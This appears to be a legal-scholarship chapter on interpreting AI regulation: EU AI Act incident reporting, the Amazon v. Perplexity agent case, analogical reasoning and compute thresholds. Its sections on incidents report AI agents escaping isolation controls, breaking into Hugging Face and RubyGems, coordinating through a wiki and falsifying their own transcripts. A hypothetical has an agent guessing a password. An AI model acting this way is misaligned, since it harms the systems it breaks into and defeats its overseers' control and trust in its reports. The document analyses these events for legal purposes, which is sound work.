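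Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full, requires these providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay. Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The drafters wrote this definition for systems and did not adapt it when they added separate duties for models.

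The words "of an AI system" are a smaller obstacle than they appear, because a model can break into something only when it is connected to tools, and a model with tools is an AI system under the Act.

The list of harms is a bigger obstacle. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch write on the legal site Lawfare that Hugging Face doesn't yet count as critical infrastructure in EU law and that nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which they say appears to mean physical objects, at least for AI systems. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems is inconclusive. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), its factors for judging harm to property include how permanent the damage is. That fits a wrecked machine better than a copied password, but it doesn't exclude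 damage to data.

On this literal reading, a developer's agents could break into another company's computers and the developer would have no duty to tell the AI Office. (California's reporting law has a similar weakness, because most of its categories require physical harm.)

The Commission does not accept that result. In paragraph 103 of its guidelines on general-purpose models, it states that serious incidents also include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". It gives cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. Exfiltration means copying the parameters out of a secure environment. In self-exfiltration, the model does the copying.

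The phrase "related to the model" leaves some doubt about whether the model must be the victim. Bastians and Herbosch argue from the word "self" that the model can also be the attacker. This argument is fairly weak, because a model that copies itself out is both the attacker and what is stolen. It doesn't follow that the paragraph covers a model that attacks someone else and leaves its own parameters where they are.

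The Code of Practice is clearer on this point. Under Measure 9.3, a provider that has signed the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach if its model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly. The duty depends on what the model caused, regardless of whose computers were affected. According to act legal, the provider has five days to send a first report of such a breach, compared with two for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

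The Code also has a clause on how to read it, which states that, because AI is developing so fast, "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important". Legislatures seldom give readers such direct instructions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the Code, similarly considers the ordinary meaning of the text, then the surrounding text and related law, and then purpose.

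### Applying the method

The harm Article 55(1)(c) addresses is probably regulators' ignorance. Bastians and Herbosch say reporting exists to help identify and reduce systemic risk, and to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what governments know. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems gives this some support, since Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning for authorities first among the purposes of reporting. That guidance concerns a separate duty, but it interprets the same definition.

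The wording supports at least two readings, and the Commission has proposed a third that it supports less clearly. The table compares how these readings apply to the break-in and to a simpler case in which someone copies a model's parameters but damages nothing.

| Reading of "serious incident" | The break-in at Hugging Face | Copied model parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to property means physical damage | Not reportable | Not reportable |
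| Property includes data and computer systems | Reportable if the harm was serious | Doubtful, because the owner still has the parameters |
| A serious cybersecurity breach is enough in itself | Reportable if the breach was serious | Reportable |

The Commission's reading best serves the rule's purpose. A regulator who learns of a break-in only if it causes damage will miss most of the evidence that agents are getting out of control. Reading "property" to include computer systems would be easier to defend from the text, but it may not be enough even for the Hugging Face incident. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents but found that other customer-facing models and data sets were unaffected, so a company could plausibly say that the harm to property was not serious.

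The incident looks serious for other reasons. Bastians and Herbosch point out that the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that some falsified their own transcripts. These facts show how badly control failed but provide little evidence of what the damage cost. They matter a great deal if the rule is meant to warn regulators about systemic risk, and much less if it is meant to record losses.

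The rest of the law mostly supports the Commission. Its description of the risks that providers must address includes cyber offence and loss of control, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports. It would be odd for the Act to require a provider to manage the risk that its model attacks others but not to report such an attack. The Act also requires adversarial testing of these models, so the fact that the agents were taking part in a test is not a good reason not to report what happened.

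But Article 3's definitions apply throughout the Act, yet the Commission's reading in effect adds a fifth kind of harm to the list when the incident involves a powerful model. A wide reading of "property" is like the wide reading of "embryo" in *Quintavalle*, because the word can have that meaning. Paragraph 103 is closer to reading "embryo" as "egg". However, leaving the definition narrow would create a real gap, which was not true of the ban on nuclear replacement in that case. A court that cared most about the gap might well accept the Commission's reading, while one that cared most about the wording would probably tell the legislature to add cybersecurity breaches to the list.

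### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission, and a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that it had received the notification (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Commission officials later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had told them about the incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

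An incident in May went differently. Independent security researchers found that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. According to Bastians and Herbosch, the agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

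Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which thousands of agents used a German wiki as a message board for several weeks. A Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) presents this as a report on the wiki. About nine days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman's quoted words don't identify the incident, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

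Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty rather narrowly. That is plausible, since the company reported what seems to be the worst of these incidents but apparently not the lesser ones. However, a wider reading of "serious incident" would help only with the incidents that companies detect. In November, Commissioner Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

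### Models that nobody has released

One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was an internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The internal model raises a separate question about scope, because the Act mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market.

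The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have said this exemption puts testing incidents out of the AI Office's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have also said that current rules do not apply to the testing phase. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected this, saying that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

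According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission also holds that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

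The rule's purpose also favours the Commission. A hacked company suffers the same harm whether or not the model that hacked it was for sale. The rule presumably excludes laboratory work because it doesn't affect outsiders, and that reason no longer applies once agents reach real computers. An accidental escape exposes outsiders to at least as much risk as a planned test would, although it is odd to call something nobody planned "testing in real-world conditions".

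Bastians and Herbosch argue that the reporting duty could still apply to this incident. The definition covers an incident to which a system "indirectly" leads, and the Code uses similar language about models. If Sol was on the market and played a part, OpenAI must report the incident, and the "relevant information" it reports would include the internal model's role. They admit that the timing is awkward, since Sol was released after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. They also note that some authors think a provider must comply from the start of development if a model is intended for the EU market, even if the rules can't be enforced until launch.

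This argument is persuasive for Hugging Face but fails when the only model involved is one its developer never intends to sell. Such a model seems to fall within the purpose of the reporting rule, but quite possibly isn't covered by its wording. Bastians and Herbosch would like to extend reporting to such models if they could foreseeably have a substantial impact within the EU, but they say it is unclear whether the Act supports that.

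### The textualist objection

Textualists hold that the law consists of the words the legislature enacted. Legislators vote on a text, but they may support it for different reasons or have no view about the case at hand. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended this position in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997). On this view, if Article 3(49) lists certain harms and leaves out cybersecurity breaches, a provider whose agents cause only a breach has nothing to report. Textualists would leave it to the legislature to change that result.

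Textualists also argue that readers can choose a purpose to suit the result they want. Scalia and Bryan Garner, in *Reading Law* (2012), point out that the purpose of any provision can be stated at several levels of abstraction. The purpose of Article 55(1)(c), for example, could be to tell regulators about serious harm that has already occurred, to keep them informed about systemic risk, or to make AI safe. The narrowest purpose supports the literal reading, the middle one supports the Commission's, and the broadest would support reporting almost anything, including a test that went slightly wrong and harmed no one.

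Reading a rule by its purpose is also difficult because legislators rarely pursue one purpose without limit. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987) that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". The negotiators of the AI Act wanted regulators to be informed, but they also wanted to protect research and spare companies some paperwork. A reader who considers only the first aim will undo compromises made for the sake of the other two. Too many reports could also defeat the purpose of reporting because, according to The New Indian Express, the AI Office has only about 125 staff to read them.

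These objections are strong against a reader who starts with a purpose and then looks for words to support it, but weaker against one who first lists the readings the words allow and uses purpose only to choose among them. A textualist also has to choose when a word like "property" has two ordinary meanings, and can't learn from a dictionary which one the drafters meant. In *Quintavalle*, the same judges who extended the definition refused to extend the ban, which is hard to explain if purpose lets judges reach any result they like.

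The choice of purpose is also less free than the objection suggests. "Make AI safe" doesn't explain why the Act has a reporting duty in addition to its duties to test and protect models. A good statement of purpose has to explain why this provision exists and why it stops where it does. Keeping regulators informed about systemic risk explains reasonably well why the duty exists, since it applies only to models with systemic risk, but not why the list of harms leaves out most cyberattacks. According to the drafting history, the drafters wrote the list for systems and then reused it. That makes an oversight more likely than a deliberate exclusion, though it doesn't settle how far a court may go in correcting one.

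The Court of Justice's formula for interpreting EU law already includes purpose, so the disagreement is about how far a reading can stretch the words. It seems reasonable to allow less stretching when the reading would be used to punish someone. A regulator can fairly ask a company to report in doubtful cases, especially since the Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. It is much harder to justify fining the company for not following a reading it could not find in the Act.

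### Which readings bind anyone

The Act binds providers, and a Court of Justice ruling on its meaning would bind the Commission and national courts. Paragraph 103 sets out the reading on which the Commission says it will base its enforcement, but it does not bind companies or courts. It matters because only the Commission enforces the rules on models. EU courts have also held, in cases such as *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), that an institution that publishes rules for its own conduct may not depart from them without good reason. A company that followed the guidelines could therefore cite them in its defence, but the Commission could not rely on them alone to prove that a company had broken the law.

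The Code is voluntary, and its effect on a provider depends on whether the provider signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed and Meta did not. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Because OpenAI agreed to report cybersecurity breaches, it would have trouble arguing that Measure 9.3 does not apply to it. A company that did not sign can still argue that Article 3(49) covers only what it lists.

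The Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for models until 2 August 2026, although the duties had applied for a year. The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents both happened before that date. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

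As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on what "serious incident" means for models, and the Commission does not appear to have amended paragraph 103. The Digital Omnibus could have rewritten the definition, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the Omnibus's main changes as the delay to the high-risk rules, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

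## Extending a rule by analogy

Some systems pose the danger a rule was written to prevent, but the rule's wording doesn't cover them. Suppose a laboratory runs a program that reads its stock lists overnight and prints work instructions for the technicians. Nobody talks to the program or sends it requests, so even the broadest reading of "chatbot" leaves it outside the rule about testing for dangerous advice. Yet it could tell a technician to mix the wrong chemicals as easily as a chatbot could. Someone might argue that its developer should have to test it anyway, because it is like a chatbot in posing the danger that made testing worthwhile.

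That argument is an analogical extension. Purposive interpretation picks a meaning that the words can bear, and the judges in *Quintavalle* claimed that a cloned embryo was an embryo. The official in Schauer's example uses a "No dogs allowed" sign to keep a bear out of a restaurant because he thinks a bear there is enough like a dog to deserve the same treatment, not because he thinks it is a dog. Extending a rule this way goes further than interpreting it and needs more authority. A company can immediately extend its own testing policy to the laboratory program, but a regulator who enforces a statute may have no power to make a similar extension. Courts in most countries refuse to extend criminal offences by analogy.

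People also use analogies in ordinary interpretation, when they know roughly what a word means but disagree about how to describe the new facts. The American lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent is an example.

### What makes two cases alike

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the usual structure of an argument by analogy in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993). It compares a source case, which the law already treats in a certain way, with a target case, which nobody has decided yet. The two share some features and differ in others, and the person making the argument concludes that the law should treat the target like the source. Since any two cases share countless features, the argument also needs a principle that explains why these shared features count and the differences don't.

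Scott Brewer's *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996) examines *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896). A thief stole Adams's money from his private cabin on the night boat from New York to Albany, even though he had locked the door and fastened the windows. An innkeeper would have had to repay him even without having been careless, but if he had been in a railway sleeping car, he would have had to prove that the railway was negligent. The steamboat carried passengers, as a train does, and rented them private rooms for the night, as an inn does.

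New York's highest court treated the boat like an inn rather than a train. It reasoned that someone who pays for a private room has to trust the owner with his belongings, and that the owner has many chances to steal them or let others do so. A passenger in an open berth on a train could not expect the same security. The boat's movement was irrelevant because it has nothing to do with why innkeepers are liable.

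Brewer calls the principle behind such an argument an "analogy-warranting rule". He says the reader first guesses a rule that would sort the known cases correctly, then checks it against those cases and against the reasons that might justify it. If the rule passes, the reader applies it to the new case by deduction. For the laboratory program, a first guess might be that developers must test any product whose instructions people are likely to follow. This rule gives the right answer for chatbots and spam filters, but it also covers satellite navigation, which may be a reason to narrow it to instructions that could do serious harm.

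### The reason model

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, gave this kind of reasoning a precise form in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). He built on HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley described in *Modeling Legal Argument* (1990). HYPO produced arguments about trade secrets by comparing a new dispute with past ones on features that each helped one side. For instance, a defendant's bribe to an employee helped the owner of the secret, and the owner's disclosures to outsiders helped the defendant. The program cited the past case that best matched the new one, then generated the other side's reply and a rebuttal. Its successors treated each feature as simply present or absent, and Horty does the same.

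In Horty's reason model, a past decision establishes that the reasons on which the court based it outweighed all the opposing reasons in that case. Later courts may not contradict this ranking.

Let U be the set of reasons on which the court based the old decision, and let O be the set of all opposing reasons in the old case. The decision establishes the ranking

O < U

meaning that the reasons in U together outweigh the reasons in O. In a new case, let F′ be the set of reasons for the same outcome and O′ the set of reasons against it. The old decision binds the new court if

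U ⊆ F′ and O′ ⊆ O

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the new case must have all the reasons that decided the old one, and no opposing reason that the old one lacked.

To decide the other way, the court would have to hold that some of the reasons in O′ outweigh the reasons in F′, which include all of U. But every reason in O′ was already in O, and under the old decision, U outweighs everything in O. Any reasons in F′ beyond U favor the same outcome, so the court is still bound.

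If either condition fails, the court can distinguish the old case by explaining how it differs from the new one, and then decide the new case on its merits.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer has to test its chatbot. The chatbot can give dangerous advice (d) and is open to the public (p), and both are reasons to require a test. A person reviews each output before it goes out (h), which is a reason not to. The regulator requires the test because of d and p. So U = {d, p}, O = {h}, and the decision establishes that {h} < {d, p}.

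A second developer builds an agent that can also give dangerous advice and is open to the public, but nobody reviews its outputs. Here F′ = {d, p} and O′ is empty. Both conditions hold, so the regulator must require a test. This result is intuitive, because if the two dangers were enough to require a test despite human review, they are enough without it.

A third developer lets the public give tasks to an agent whose tools work only on a closed test network of dummy websites. This confinement (c) is an opposing reason that was absent in the chatbot case. Because {c} is not contained in {h}, the regulator can distinguish the chatbot decision and exempt the agent.

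The regulator doesn't have to exempt the agent, though, and should probably hesitate to. The closed network keeps the agent from spending real money but doesn't protect a user who acts on its dangerous advice. If the regulator does exempt the agent, it establishes that {d, p} < {c}, and the next agent with the same three features will be exempt too. If it requires a test, it establishes the reverse. It could still exempt an agent with both human review and a closed network, because it would not have weighed h and c together in any decision.

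Under the reason model, a regulator that cites fewer reasons also commits itself in more cases. Suppose the chatbot was popular with children, and the regulator knew this but based its decision only on d and p. For the decision to bind the regulator in a later case, d and p are enough, even if the new system is not popular with children. Under a stricter alternative, the result model, the decision would bind the regulator only if the new system had every feature that favoured testing the chatbot, including its popularity with children.

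The formal model is useful only after someone has described the new system in terms of its features, which is often the hard part. For example, the model doesn't determine whether an agent is open to the public when its only users are other companies' programs. If the agent counts as open to the public, the chatbot decision binds the regulator; otherwise, the regulator can distinguish that decision.

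### An agent goes shopping

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser much like Google Chrome but with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to Judge Milan Smith's 2026 appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the browser runs on the shopper's own computer, where it requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon's own expert conceded this, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

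Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use its store. When the Assistant began shopping there anyway, Amazon's main objection was that it did not identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a short label called a user-agent string, and Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if that label had identified it. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) of 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", and it sued within days.

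Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the mid-1980s. It is primarily a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer (a category that includes computers used in interstate commerce) without authorization or beyond what was authorized, that it obtained information this way, and that the resulting loss was at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute, and that claim depended on the same question.

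Both companies had money at stake. Perplexity said Amazon disliked agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, which brought in roughly $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon, which had launched its own shopping agents, said it was protecting customers' accounts.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while a case is pending) against Perplexity. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary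 Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet*. She had earlier called the dispute a close case. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put her order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### A browser or an intruder

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Nobody thinks Apple enters Amazon's computers when Safari does this. Perplexity considered it decisive that the request came from the shopper's machine and that the software had no aims beyond the ones the shopper gave it.

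Amazon compared Perplexity to a burglar, arguing in its complaint that a trespass committed with "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). The comparison depends on Amazon having told Perplexity to keep out and on Perplexity's servers having kept directing the agent in.

Amazon also cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and with its users' consent it caused promotional messages to go out inside Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable because Power continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity cited *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook when it only copied data that Facebook had already sent to users.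 Amazon replied that the extension was passive, whereas the Assistant moves around the store.

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to Brittain's *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*.

Orin Kerr, a law professor who has written extensively about the Act, also compares shared passwords to keys. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), he argues that someone who borrows a password has the account holder's authorization only while acting as the account holder's agent. He cites a case about an employee who had the key to his employer's house so that he could feed the pets. Under Kerr's test, the employee may use the key to feed the pets but not for his own ends. The comparison leaves open whether a shopper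 is more like a homeowner, who can lend a key to anyone, or a hotel guest, who may be forbidden by the hotel to lend it.

The table applies these three comparisons to the Assistant and to two invented variations on it.

| Comparison | The Assistant as the court described it | The same agent, run entirely on Perplexity's servers | The Assistant buys something the shopper did not ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
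| The shopper's own browser | The shopper accesses Amazon | Unclear, because the shopper gives the order but Perplexity's machine sends the request | Unclear, because the shopper's machine sends the request but nobody gave the order |
| An outsider told to keep out | Perplexity accesses Amazon without authorization | The same | The same |
| A borrowed key | Authorized, if a shopper may lend the key | The same | Not authorized, because the agent went beyond its errand |

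The browser comparison gives a clear answer for the real product because both of Perplexity's decisive features are present. Each variation lacks one of them, and the comparison alone doesn't show which matters more.

### The appeal and what followed

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The three judges thought neither precedent matched perfectly. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and the Assistant appeared to do more than BrandTotal's extension. Smith therefore relied mainly on the words of the Act. To "access" a computer is to enter it, and the Act punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so the judges asked whether Perplexity used it to enter Amazon's computers. They thought that the shopper did the entering, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did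 not enter by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

In Horty's terms, *Power Ventures* establishes that an owner's warning can outweigh users' consent. Perplexity had also received a warning and had its users' consent, so the precedent would seem binding except that Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's. The lack of contact was enough to distinguish the case because it is a new opposing reason, at least if Power's own computers did contact Facebook's, as the earlier opinion implied.

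The court gave two further reasons. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime for asking a browser to buy something. Both reasons justify caution about this statute, but they have little bearing on who should be responsible for agents under other laws.

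Smith kept the ruling narrow. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether a different record might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to have entered Amazon's computers itself. Amazon also remains free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon was by then relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

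The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, and an Amazon spokesperson offered a milder comparison. She said shopping agents are like food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. This comparison still treats the owner's consent as decisive but doesn't imply a break-in. It suits a contract claim better than the burglary comparison does, although a restaurant that refuses a delivery app usually can't stop a customer from sending a friend to collect the food.

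At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the court had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Both developments are consistent with the narrow August ruling. An employee who logs in to Amazon is a person, not a tool, and if the mobile version connects to Amazon through Perplexity's servers, the fact that decided the appeal is absent.

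### When an agent breaks in unasked

Intent was easy to find in the shopping case because shoppers told the Assistant to go to Amazon, but it is much harder to find when an agent enters a computer that nobody told it to enter, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent when a parcel will arrive. The courier's tracking page is down, so the agent guesses an employee's password and reads the delivery database. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, partly to spare people who open someone else's files by mistake.

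If the agent is like the shopper's own browser, then the shopper accessed the database, but the shopper only wanted to know about a parcel. Perplexity argued that its software has no intent apart from what the user directs. That may be right, but then there is no intent to assign to anyone when the software goes beyond those directions. Comparing the developer to an outsider told to keep out is less persuasive here, because the courier never warned the developer and the developer didn't know about the break-in. If anyone chose to guess the password, it was the agent, but the agent is not a "whoever" on the Ninth Circuit's reading.

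At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Answering yes would not help the courier much, because courts would still need a principle for attributing the agent's intent to a person or company, and neither comparison supplies one.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) may be the closest precedent. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and disabled computers across the United States. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the Act, as it then stood, required him to intend the unauthorized access but not the damage. Morris had written his program to guess passwords and exploit security flaws. The developer of the parcel agent did not plan for it to do either, so the court's reason for upholding Morris's conviction does not apply.

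A developer has a weaker excuse if its agents have broken into other computers several times and it releases them again unchanged. Courts sometimes treat a person who is practically certain of a result as intending it. But a developer who knows only that its agents might break in somewhere is reckless at most, and recklessness about access is not enough under this provision. Negligence law, which requires reasonable care, seems a better fit for such accidents, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule out negligence claims.

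### Does analogy hide the real decision?

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008) that there is no distinctive method of reasoning by analogy. On their view, a judge can't decide a case by similarity, because everything is similar to everything else in some respect. A judge who says that two cases are alike is relying on either a rule that makes certain features important or an intuition, and calling the cases similar hides this basis for the decision.

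The browser comparison gives this objection some support. "It is like Safari" could mean that responsibility follows the person who gives the order, or that it follows the machine that sends the request. Both principles give the same result for the Assistant, so Perplexity did not have to choose between them. The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the path of the requests. That makes the path a proxy, so a company that moved the same agent from shoppers' computers to its own servers might become liable, even though the shopper would get the same service and Amazon would face much the same risks.

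Sunstein replies that people can often agree on a case before they agree on a theory. He calls these incompletely theorized agreements. Three judges can all hold that the shopper accesses Amazon, even if one cares most about consumer choice, another about vague criminal laws and another about dictionary definitions. If they first had to agree on a general theory of responsibility for AI agents, they might never decide the case, or they might settle on a bad theory because agents are new and changing quickly. Smith expressly declined to establish a new legal regime for agents and tied the ruling to the technology described in the filings.

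This reply is fairly convincing as a defence of courts, which must decide the dispute in front of them, but it is less helpful to a developer who is designing next year's agent and needs to know which features will matter. It also depends on people starting from the same source case. Judge Chesney reportedly relied on *Power Ventures*, the appeals judges found that it didn't fit, and comparing the cases more closely would not have shown who was right. The text of the Act and the rule of lenity did more to settle the appeal than either side's analogy.

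Brewer's account suggests a reasonable compromise in which the regulator states the principle behind an analogy but keeps it modest. The regulator who extends the chatbot rule to the laboratory program doesn't need a theory of AI risk, but should give the reason for the extension, which is that technicians will follow the program's instructions and could be seriously hurt, rather than say that the program is "like a chatbot". The developer of an app that suggests recipes could then work out whether the rule is likely to be extended to that app too.

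## Finding out why a rule was written

Purposive interpretation and analogy both depend on knowing why a rule exists, which can be hard to find out for AI rules. The people who wrote the rule may have had several reasons or kept them private, and a reason that was sound at the time may no longer hold.

Training compute thresholds show all of these difficulties. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and several AI laws impose some duties only for models above a set number. Such a number leaves no room for generous interpretation, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations falls below a threshold of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), however dangerous it is. But anyone who can change the threshold or make exceptions to it needs to know what it was for.

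### Where reasons are recorded

The EU treaties require EU laws to state their reasons, and the AI Act opens with 180 numbered recitals that explain the articles after them. Parliament and the member states adopted the recitals together with the articles, so the recitals are probably the closest thing to official reasons. However, the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Negotiators know this, and sometimes put into a recital what they could not get into an article. A recital is therefore good evidence of a provision's purpose, but weak evidence where it goes further than the provision.

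In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the committee report, which congressional committee staff write to explain a bill to other members. American judges disagree about whether to read these reports, and textualists such as Justice Scalia say they should not. The dispute resurfaced in *FS Credit v. Saba*, a Supreme Court case about investment funds. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that judges who discard legislative history give more power to their own policy views. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Barrett v. Justice Jackson On Textualism* (2026), a blog post that largely favours Justice Barrett's side, concedes that textualists have not answered newer research on how Congress works.

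Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). The staff rated committee reports among the most reliable records of what a bill meant, and speeches by ordinary members among the least. Staff write the reports, so they had an interest in rating them highly. Still, a report seems fairly trustworthy on what problem a bill was meant to solve. It is less trustworthy on what one disputed word means, because a lobbyist who failed to change the bill may have gotten a sentence into the report.

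Impact assessments explain a proposed law, which may be quite different by the time it is adopted. The European Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 AI Act proposal does not explain the threshold for general-purpose models, because negotiators added the threshold later.

Regulators also explain rules after they take effect, in guidance and public answers to questions. These explanations are a good guide to how the regulator will enforce a rule but a weaker guide to what the legislature wanted, because a regulator may prefer the reason that gives it the most room to act.

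Companies also publish reasons for their own rules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It explained that the tests would include a safety margin, so that a model would be unlikely to become dangerous between tests. Because this explanation comes from the people who wrote the rule and can revise it, it is better evidence of the rule's purpose than a court usually has when interpreting a statute. But a company with products to sell is less likely to publish reasons such as cost or competition.

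### What the thresholds were for

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, explains that this threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. In an earlier set from December 2023, the Commission said the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

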